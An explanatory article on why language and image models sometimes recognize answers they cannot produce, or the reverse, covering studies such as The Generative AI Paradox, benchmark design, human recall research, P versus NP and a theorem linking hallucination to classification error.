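# Gaps between what AI models can recognize and what they can produce

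## What it means for a model to recognize something and to produce it

A language or image model can often recognize something it fails to produce, or produce something it fails to recognize. Production, which many papers call generation, means giving an answer, text, proof or image without seeing any candidates. Recognition means working with content that someone supplies, such as by picking an option, judging the content or answering questions about it. Checking, which many papers call verification, is the kind of recognition in which the model has to say whether one given answer is right.

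In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open language model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. Yet when asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, the model gave "True" a probability of 0.980.

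The model appears to recognize the maker of the bus without being able to produce the name, but this depends on which wrong answers it has to reject and how strictly its own answers are graded. The wrong answer "BMW Group" also scored 0.980, and the samples included plain "Volvo", which the researchers counted as correct.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might assign, say, 0.95 to "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of others. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. Otherwise it draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls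 how often unlikely tokens come up.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

*P*(answer | question) = *P*(token 1 | question) × *P*(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Multiplying tends to give long answers low scores, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. In the bus example, this raises the score for "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114.

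One output shows only a little of this distribution. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that answer "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. On facts from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time. The top-five figure is a generous measure of knowledge, because a model can be counted as correct when it spreads its probability over five plausible cities and one of them is right.

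### Six ways to ask about the capital of France

An elicitation format is the way a researcher tests an ability. The same small fact looks like this in the common ones:

| Format | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer (production) | "What is the capital of France?" | It writes "Paris" |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with Paris, London, Lyon and Marseille as options | It picks Paris |
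| Yes/no judgment (checking) | "Is Paris the capital of France?" and, separately, "Is London the capital of France?" | It says yes to Paris and no to London |
| Questions about a text | A passage about France, perhaps one the model wrote, and a question about which city the passage calls the capital | It gives the city named in the passage |
| Probability comparison | "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London", with no question | The Paris sentence gets the higher probability |
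| Probe | The question followed by "Paris", then the question followed by "London" | A classifier that reads the model's activations scores Paris higher |

On a multiple-choice question, a model only has to distinguish one correct answer from a few wrong ones, whereas without options it has to produce any one of the possible correct answers itself. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example of a question on which DeepSeek v3 picks the right option but writes a wrong answer when the options are removed.

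A model's multiple-choice score also depends on the scoring method. Some researchers let the model write its choice, while others compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that comparing probabilities gave lower scores on every multiple-choice benchmark it examined.

Forced choice by probability and free production use the same probability distribution, as Hu and Frank (2024) point out in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Suppose a weak model, after "The capital of France is", gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05, "London" 0.02, and most of the rest to words like "a" and "located". In a forced choice between the two cities, it always picks "Paris", but when it writes freely, it starts with "Paris" only about once in twenty samples.

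Asking a model questions about a text tests whether it can use the information in the text. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) uses this test on models' own writing. In a story about three friends building a house, GPT-4 described years of "sketching designs", but it then answered that the story contained only one sketched design.

Researchers can test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this direct measurement with prompting. Given the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can check whether the model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, or can put the phrase inside a question and ask which word is likely to come next. The question also tests the model's ability to report on grammar. Across six models,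 direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. A failure on the question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the grammar. Direct measurement isn't always possible, because companies that sell access to closed models often withhold the probabilities.

When a model reads text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to extract a piece of information from these activations instead of from the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on other questions, with answers labelled right or wrong, and then had it score new answers. For the Volvo bus question, they had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each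 answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. But the probe is a separate tool built by the researchers. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, though the model might not use it when it answers.

### Guessing, and how wrong the wrong answers are

A model that guesses blindly among four options scores 25% on average, while one that guesses at a free answer scores close to zero. Chance correction puts both formats on one scale, where blind guessing counts as zero. It subtracts the chance score from the model's score, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score. A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. If the same model gets 60% of the free answers right, the apparent ten-point gap disappears.

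A model can get some yes/no judgments right by giving the same answer every time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this with a baseline that depends on how often the candidates are wrong. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a model that always says yes is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts. With equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, the baseline is 50%. The paper subtracts this baseline from the model's accuracy and does not rescale the result.

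Random guessing is sometimes too low a baseline for multiple-choice scores. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions with four options, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The options themselves therefore contain clues to the answer. A model that also sees the question may not rely on these clues, but a standard correction for chance doesn't account for them.

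The choice of wrong answers matters at least as much as their number. Davidson and colleagues remark that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". A hard negative is a wrong answer that is plausible and only subtly wrong. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were easy to reject and 19% of the time when they were hard negatives, while human accuracy stayed high throughout.

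Hu and Frank suggest that these hard negatives may be why production exceeded recognition in that work. If they are right, researchers can change the size of the gap, and perhaps reverse it, by choosing different wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues drew most of their candidate answers from the model's own samples, which is how "BMW" got onto the list. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all their scoring methods would have ranked the answers similarly.

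### Recall, recognition and first words

Psychologists have studied the same split in people for decades. Recall means bringing something back from memory, and recognition means identifying it when it appears. Recognition is usually easier. In one experiment in *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect*, participants tested on recognition correctly recognized 6.50 words on average, while those tested on recall remembered 1.16. A common explanation is that recall requires searching memory and then judging the result, while recognition requires only the judgment.

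Recall can also be better than recognition. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 students learn 48 word pairs, such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT, until they could recall the second word of every pair when given the first, twice in a row. He then gave them a printed list of 96 words and asked them to tick the second words they had learned. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48. Tulving argued that TOOTH was a better cue for the memory than ACHE alone, and that recall could not have exceeded recognition if the cues had been identical.

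Surnames produce a much larger effect. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people which surnames on a list they recognized as famous, then gave them cues and asked them to recall the same names. They had failed to recognize 53.4% of the names they later recalled. In a similar test, *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (Muter, 1984) found a failure rate of 1.4% for names with only one well-known bearer, such as Kierkegaard. "Cooper" could refer to many people, but the cue "James Fenimore" identifies the novelist. At least for names, the exception seems to arise because the surname alone is an ambiguous cue.

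Children usually understand words before they say them. In *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension*, 15-month-old infants understood about 51% of the words on a standard checklist and said about 6%. Three months later, the figures were 61% and 17%. Pronouns are an exception. According to *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, children say "him" and "her" from the age of two or three but usually do not understand them as adults do before six.

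Language models can show something like the usual human pattern, in which recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in the order of the source text and in reverse. One reverse question was which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). When the models had to answer freely and without reasoning first, all but one did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 scored 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from options, nine found the reverse questions easier and four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues compare this to the feeling of knowing, in which people expect to recognize an answer that they cannot recall, but they do not claim that models remember as people do. Each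 question had its own three wrong options, so the result depends on those options being about equally tempting in both directions.

### Why the direction of a test matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and people treat its score as a measure of an ability. A benchmark has construct validity to the extent that its score does measure that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some items and 18.5% used it for all of them, although most people who use a language model want it to write something.

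Multiple-choice results can be a poor substitute for free answers. Chandak and colleagues gave a small model hard mathematics problems with and without answer options, then checked how often it was right or wrong on the same problems in both formats. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, mostly because the model picked the right option on problems it could not solve without options. Several models also changed rank when they had to answer without options.

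People also make the opposite inference when they use a model that writes good answers to grade others' answers. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used a language model for at least part of the scoring.

There are four main views of where these gaps come from:

- Production outruns understanding: training on expert text teaches a model to write like an expert without the understanding a human expert would need, an idea known as the generative AI paradox.
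- Checking is easier than making, so a model can often judge an answer that it could not have found.
- The test creates much of the gap, because each format brings its own difficulties and its own clues.
- A model's concepts do not hold together across tasks, as when ChatGPT-5 redrew film posters from memory with about 6% of the details wrong but got 45% wrong when it described them in words, a result that Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) report in *Modal Aphasia*.

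## The view that production outruns understanding

People who write a good summary of an article have usually understood it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Peter West, Ximing Lu and colleagues argue that this isn't true of generative models, which learn by imitating skilled work directly. They call this a paradox because a model can write at a level few people could match, yet make mistakes that most people would avoid.

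The researchers ran their language tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between July and September 2023. They also tested image systems from the same period. These systems are all now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### A comparison between models and people

West and colleagues state their hypothesis as a comparison between a model and a person who is equally good at production:

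*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

Here *t* is a task, *g* is a production score, *u* is an understanding score and ε is a margin. If a person matches the model's production score on a task, the person's understanding score should be clearly higher than the model's. The margin has to be "reasonably large", but the researchers never give it a value.

The formula compares a model's recognition score with that of people who have similar production scores, not with the model's own production score. Suppose a model and a person both write acceptable answers to 80% of a set of questions. When choosing from options, the model is right 85% of the time and the person 97%. The model recognizes answers better than it produces them, but the paradox still holds if 12 points is a large enough margin. Evidence that a model can recognize answers it cannot write therefore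 doesn't refute the hypothesis, and a low recognition score confirms it only if people with similar production scores do better.

The researchers measured understanding in two ways. In selective evaluation, the model must choose the right answer from a set of candidates. In interrogative evaluation, it must answer questions about a text or image that a model has generated.

### Choosing the right answer

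The selective evaluation used 13 language datasets covering common sense, dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization and inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first wrote their own answers, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether the answers were acceptable. The models then chose from candidate answers to the same questions. For comparison, workers made the same choices and graded the human-written answers that came with the datasets.

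Models and people rarely score equally on production, so the researchers looked for cases where a model produced at least as well as people but chose worse. They assumed that people who could match the model's production would choose even better. In 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models fit this pattern, and in 7 both did. Workers also often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, mostly because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant and more informative.

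The most striking result was on XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100% to 19% when it faced hard negatives. To make these, the researchers replaced up to two names or other entities in the source text with others from the same document, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. Each question had three wrong options, so GPT-4 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something made it favour the wrong summaries. GPT-4 had written all the wrong summaries and a person had written the right one, so it may have preferred its own style, and the experiment cannot rule this out. The researchers made hard negatives for only one other language dataset, FaithDial, where the results looked substantially different.

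The image tests gave a similar result. OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption, had to pick the matching image from two. It was always right when the wrong image came from an unrelated caption, but its accuracy fell to about 69% when the wrong image came from the same caption and contained a subtle mistake. Guessing would score 50%. People scored between 86% and 100% on these harder pairs, depending on the dataset.

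### Questions about the model's own work

For the interrogative tests, West and colleagues often reversed a dataset's usual task. They gave the model a news summary, had it write a matching article, and then asked it to pick the best summary of that article. In the dialogue version, the model wrote the conversation leading up to a given line and was then asked to pick that line as the continuation. Although the researchers used only texts that workers had judged correct, the models still made frequent errors, and people who read the same texts consistently did better.

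For images, the researchers asked 1,871 questions about pictures that the image generator Midjourney had made from 100 prompts. People answered 96% to 98% of them correctly across four sets of prompts. The best version of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, scored 85% to 91%. Google's chatbot Bard scored 56% to 74%.

The story about three friends building a house comes from a smaller set of examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether the friends added the plumbing before or after the walls and roof, and it answered that the story suggested they added it after. The researchers marked this wrong because builders usually install plumbing before they close the walls. But the story mentions the plumbing after the walls and roof, so GPT-4's answer is a fair reading. Because the researchers wrote these questions by hand and looked for simple ones that GPT-4 got wrong, the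 examples illustrate such errors but don't show how common they are.

### Why production might come first

West and colleagues propose several possible causes as hypotheses for others to test. The first is the training objective, which rewards a model for reproducing its data and rewards understanding only when it helps the model do so. They suggest that people learn in ways that go beyond reproducing what they see and hear.

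A second possible cause is that a language model learns to imitate a medium, such as text by millions of people, rather than one author with a consistent set of beliefs and intentions. The model can do well in training by getting the style and overall shape of a document right, and the researchers think it may then neglect the details that comprehension questions test.

The amount of training data may add to this gap. An average reader would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia alone. A model trained on so much text can often reuse a solution from its training data where a person would have to reason. The researchers also point to economic pressure. Production is harder for people, so they value it more, and developers may therefore favor designs that are good at it.

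None of the 2023 experiments separates these causes. They show differences between models and people, and every model in the language tests had the same kind of training objective.

### What the 2023 tests left open

The tests graded production and recognition differently. Crowd workers judged the free answers and could accept anything reasonable, while multiple-choice answers had to match a fixed key. One example question was why Austin, after a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink. GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax and unwind, which is a sensible answer. Given the options "Settle down", "Go to the bar" and "Order a drink", it picked "Go to the bar", but the key listed "Settle down" as correct. GPT-4 apparently understood why Austin went out but lost the point over which phrase best expressed his reason.

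People had to match the same key as the models when they chose, so the difference in grading can't by itself explain why people did better. But that difference does make the models' production scores a poor baseline for their recognition scores.

The human production scores have a different problem. The researchers describe 11 of the 13 datasets as recognition tasks by design. In those datasets, the human-written answer was the correct multiple-choice option, such as "Settle down", which someone had written for the test and not as a reply to a question. Workers unsurprisingly preferred GPT-4's full sentences, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well people write when they are trying to answer.

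The people who wrote these answers also did not choose among the options. The formula is about a person who produces as well as the model, but the data compare the averages of two groups. The human choices were majority votes among three workers. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be right about 94% of the time. The models had no such advantage, and at temperature 1 they did not always give their most likely answer.

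In the image tests, Midjourney made the pictures, while CLIP and OpenCLIP chose between them. The researchers' definition allows for separate systems, which they used because image generators were weaker at understanding than specialist models. The results can show that AI systems in 2023 were better at drawing than at recognizing, by human standards, but not that any one system made something it failed to understand.

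| Source of the captions | Midjourney draws a matching image | OpenCLIP picks the matching image | People pick the matching image |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 82% | 93% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 85% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 85% | 97% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 85% | 100% |

On three of the four datasets, OpenCLIP's recognition score is higher than Midjourney's production score. After correction for chance, OpenCLIP's scores drop to between 63% and 71%, and it stays ahead only on DrawBench. Midjourney also made four images per caption, and the researchers scored its success per caption, reasoning that users pick the best of the four. None of this affects the comparison between OpenCLIP and people, who did better on every dataset. But the researchers assumed that an average person would draw worse than Midjourney, without asking anyone to draw the images.

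The researchers similarly assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing at least as well as they answered questions about the models' texts. This seems reasonable for most writing, and an experiment with programmers partly supports it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers understood code they had written themselves better than code they had generated with a language model. But the same result means that people who use a language model can also hand in work they only partly understand. Some participants could not remember their own solution because they had copied it from the model.

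People also treat production and comprehension differently in some respects. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) draws on an earlier experiment about which of two people in a sentence comes to mind next. Participants favored the grammatical subject more when interpreting than when producing, by 16.8% for one class of verbs and 35.2% for another. The difference is in preference, not skill, but it makes people a less simple baseline than the formula suggests.

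The first version of *The Generative AI Paradox* also reports the opposite pattern when GPT-4 had to write under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 often failed, and it was often better at judging whether its output met the constraint than at meeting it. The researchers suggest that precise constraints are easy to judge and hard to satisfy. The paradox could still hold here, since they describe the judging as trivial for people, but whether a model is better at judging or producing clearly depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues, who study the gap on factual questions, likewise treat the paradox as a finding about a different class of task, which may have a different cause.

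### Grading trivia answers

Several groups followed up on the paradox in 2024, mostly without comparing models with people. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that answer questions well can also grade answers to them. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 on 905 trivia questions. Each model answered the questions and then graded the answers of the other two and of Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, without seeing the correct answers.

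The last column of this table shows roughly what a grader would score by accepting every answer, based on how often the graded models were right.

| Grader | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy when grading | Accuracy from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded less accurately than they answered, which Oh and colleagues take as a sign of the paradox. PaLM 2 seems to be an exception, but it did no better than a grader that accepts every answer. Of the three models, only GPT-4 did clearly better than that. On questions it had answered correctly itself, PaLM 2 rejected only 16% of other models' wrong answers, while GPT-4 rejected 80%.

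GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate at grading answers than at answering questions, mostly because of Vicuna's answers, which often ran on into new questions. GPT-4 graded the answers of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.87, about the same as its accuracy when answering, but its accuracy on Vicuna's answers was only 0.64. The lower average may be due more to untidy answers than to the facts in them.

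The results on the models' own answers are harder to explain away. GPT-4 failed to mark about 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct, and GPT-3.5 failed to mark 18%. Each model had just given the right answer, so it can't simply have lacked the fact. Oh and colleagues also count it as paradoxical when a model accepts a right answer to a question it got wrong, which GPT-4 did in 35 of 45 cases. But we would expect the same result from a model that recognizes an answer it can't recall, as people often do.

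### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared a model's production and recognition on the same set of answers. The model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them all and picked the best. The production score was the score of an answer chosen at random, and the recognition score was the score of the model's pick. They then subtracted the production score from the recognition score.

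A model that picked blindly would do no better than the random choice, so its difference would be zero. A difference of zero therefore means that the model's judgment added nothing, not that the model is equally good at both tasks.

The researchers tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite false answers, and instruction following. By their count, the models' choices were not reliably better than random ones in 54 of 56 tests. Some were much worse than random. When Llama 2 7B picked among its own trivia answers, its accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The two exceptions were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1.

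These results support a narrower claim than the paradox. Jiang and colleagues had no human comparison. They also started by assuming that recognition is no better than production, and data that fail to overturn this assumption do not prove it. The method also leaves some models little room to improve. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, choosing between them can't change the result, and GPT-4 was already right on 93.6% of the mathematics problems. The strongest models tended to show small gains, as one would expect if the ability to judge answers grew with general ability.

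The difficulty of the wrong answers also mattered here. When the researchers replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, recognition scores rose far above production scores. A model's own mistakes are almost by definition hard for it to distinguish from correct answers, because it assigned them enough probability to generate them.

Jiang and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of the training-objective explanation. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, but Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 learned largely by filling in missing or corrupted parts of a text. Both were better than chance at picking among their own answers, with gains of 5.8 and 4.2 points on trivia and 6.0 and 4.8 on the questions that invite false answers, as West and colleagues' explanation would predict. But the Flan models also differ from the others in training data and other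 parts of training, and Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing a firm conclusion.

*Can I understand what I create?* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the interrogative test to seven models. A model might, for example, have to write a paragraph of exactly 56 words and then, in a separate session, count the words in it. GPT-4 was consistent only 31% of the time on average across seven tasks. This is weak evidence about understanding, partly because the score does not separate bad writing from bad reading. A model that writes 63 words and then correctly counts 63 still fails. Several of the tasks were also about counting words or recalling the catalogue numbers of papers. Qwen1.5 7B, a much smaller model, averaged 41%, which is another reason to doubt that the test measures understanding.

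### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison between models and people with models from 2025 or 2026. Some recent image results suggest the opposite. In *GENIUS* (2026), for instance, image models often understood what a request called for but failed to draw it.

The closest repeat with language models uses computer code. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, the last at two levels of reasoning effort. They kept only programming problems that every model had solved with working code. Without running anything, each model then had to predict its own program's output for a series of test inputs. It got credit for a program only if every output was right.

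| Model | Short, basic problems (HumanEval) | Competition problems (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 57.3% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 61.6% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 64.0% |

Gao and colleagues see a gap between writing code and reasoning about it, since every program in the test worked. The gap almost disappears for the strongest model on the basic problems. It remains large on the competition problems, but the scoring is strict. Those problems had about 15 test inputs each, so a model whose errors were independent would need to get about 97% of individual outputs right to score 64%. The production score is 100% only because the researchers removed every problem that any of the models failed to solve.

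The models did better on their own code than on code from other models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own solutions to the basic problems but only 48.7% on solutions from o1 at low effort, although both sets of programs worked. Models seem to follow a program better when they wrote it or write in a similar style, which is some evidence against the idea that production and understanding are unrelated in these models.

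Tracing a program by hand is also only one part of understanding it. A programmer may know what a sorting function does and still slip when tracing it on a long list. Gao and colleagues did not ask programmers to trace the same code, so their results cannot show whether people who write equally good programs would trace it better.

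## The view that checking is easier than making

West and colleagues expected AI models to be better at producing than at understanding. Computer scientists have long expected the reverse for many problems, because a solution can be slow to find and quick to check. To check a completed Sudoku grid, for example, a person confirms that it keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the solution requires a search. There are 9⁵¹ ways to fill a grid with 51 empty squares, a 49-digit number, and although logic quickly eliminates most of them, a hard puzzle can still take an hour.

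### P and NP

A computer solves an ordinary Sudoku in a fraction of a second, so theorists study how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that any problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly.

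*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer. But nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. A fast method for this problem, or for any of the tens of thousands of problems equivalent to it, would give a fast method for all of them.

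Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but the general gap between solving and checking has remained a conjecture since 1971, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, a piece about a public attempt to find a proof with AI agents. The question was still open in early December 2026.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT had to grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for *n* variables and some constant *c* above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. 3-SAT is therefore easier than many researchers had assumed, but Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new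 for problems such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not imply P ≠ NP, because such computations could be much weaker than ordinary ones. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it after the November one.

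Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not tell us how well a given language model makes and checks things. It would mean that no fast algorithm solves every instance of the hardest problems in NP, but programs could still solve the instances people care about. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. AI models, for example, now find proofs of many hard theorems without any such general method. Fortnow admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to foresee this in 2022.

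Quick checks are also less common than the Sudoku example suggests. A list of 300 mutual friends shows that such a group exists, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that no such group exists. Many questions people ask language models have no quick check either. To check an answer about which company makes the Volvo B58, a model needs the same fact it would need to give the answer. P versus NP has no bearing on such questions, and any advantage for checking must come from how models learn.

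### A lower bound on a model's errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem connecting the ability to produce valid answers with the ability to judge them. Their intuition is that producing is harder because the producer implicitly has to judge every answer it might give.

The theorem begins with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements *V* and errors *E*. The training text contains only valid statements. After training, the model gives every statement some probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors.

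Kalai and colleagues then turn the model into a classifier. They set a threshold of 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and label a statement as valid if the model's probability of writing it is above the threshold. The test for this classifier is half valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half errors, drawn at random. The theorem says that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

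The proof covers the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all the errors, each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model writes one of them more than a tenth of the time.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If the model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text, then about a tenth of its output also falls below the threshold. Very little of this output can be valid, because each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are few valid statements compared with errors, so the rest must be errors. Each kind of classifier mistake can occur on only half of the test, so the rates of the two kinds add up to twice the classifier's overall error rate.

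The correction terms account for what this argument leaves out. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is the maximum combined probability of valid statements below the threshold. The term δ measures miscalibration, defined here as the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

The theorem also holds for answers to questions. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of people and guesses uniformly among 365 dates for the rest. Each guess has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts only the dates that the model has learned. It wrongly rejects a fifth of the right dates and makes no other mistakes, which gives it an error rate of 10%. With δ at zero, the theorem puts the model's error rate at 19.7% or more, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

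In this example, the classifier fails on exactly the people whose birthdays the model doesn't know. Its error rate is half the model's error rate when generating only because half of the test consists of random wrong dates, which it rejects along with everything else to which the model assigns low probability. The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot write reliably unless its probabilities separate valid statements from errors, but not that a model can check facts it cannot produce.

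The bound also weakens when there are few possible errors. A true-or-false question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |*V*|/|*E*| equals 1 and the bound is never above zero. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version in which the factor of 2 shrinks as the number of options falls. With two options the factor is 1, and the classifier has no advantage.

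The bound also depends on δ. The usual training objective keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can make δ large. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound allows this because the model is so badly calibrated that its δ is large. The theorem therefore applies mainly to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and less to the chatbots that companies build from them.

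The theorem's classifier also relies only on the model's probability of writing an answer. That probability can differ a lot from the model's judgment when prompted to evaluate the answer, as it did for Gemma 2 9B and the Volvo bus. The theorem doesn't limit how well or badly a model judges answers when prompted. The theorem's test uses random errors, while a checker in practice must often handle hard negatives, including a model's own plausible mistakes.

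### Producing a language without identifying it

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves a theorem that seems to count against this view. In its setting, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the sentences that follow some grammar. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner can look up whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it never sees examples of strings from outside the secret language and gets no feedback on its guesses.

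In the identification task, the learner guesses the language after each new string, and it succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on. In the generation task, it must produce a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared, again without mistakes from some point on. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning a list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

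They illustrate the difference with evenly spaced numbers. Each candidate language is a sequence such as 4, 7, 10, …, which continues forever either upward or in both directions. A learner that sees 10 and 16 can safely produce 22, 28 and 34, because the language contains them whether the true spacing is 1, 2, 3 or 6.

Identifying the language is much harder. Suppose the adversary reveals −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the learner guesses "every integer from −1 up". The adversary then reveals −2 and goes on counting upward until the learner guesses "every integer from −2 up", then reveals −3, and so on. If the learner ever stops making these guesses, the adversary keeps counting upward, and the learner never names the right language. If the learner keeps making them, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the language is all the integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely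 often.

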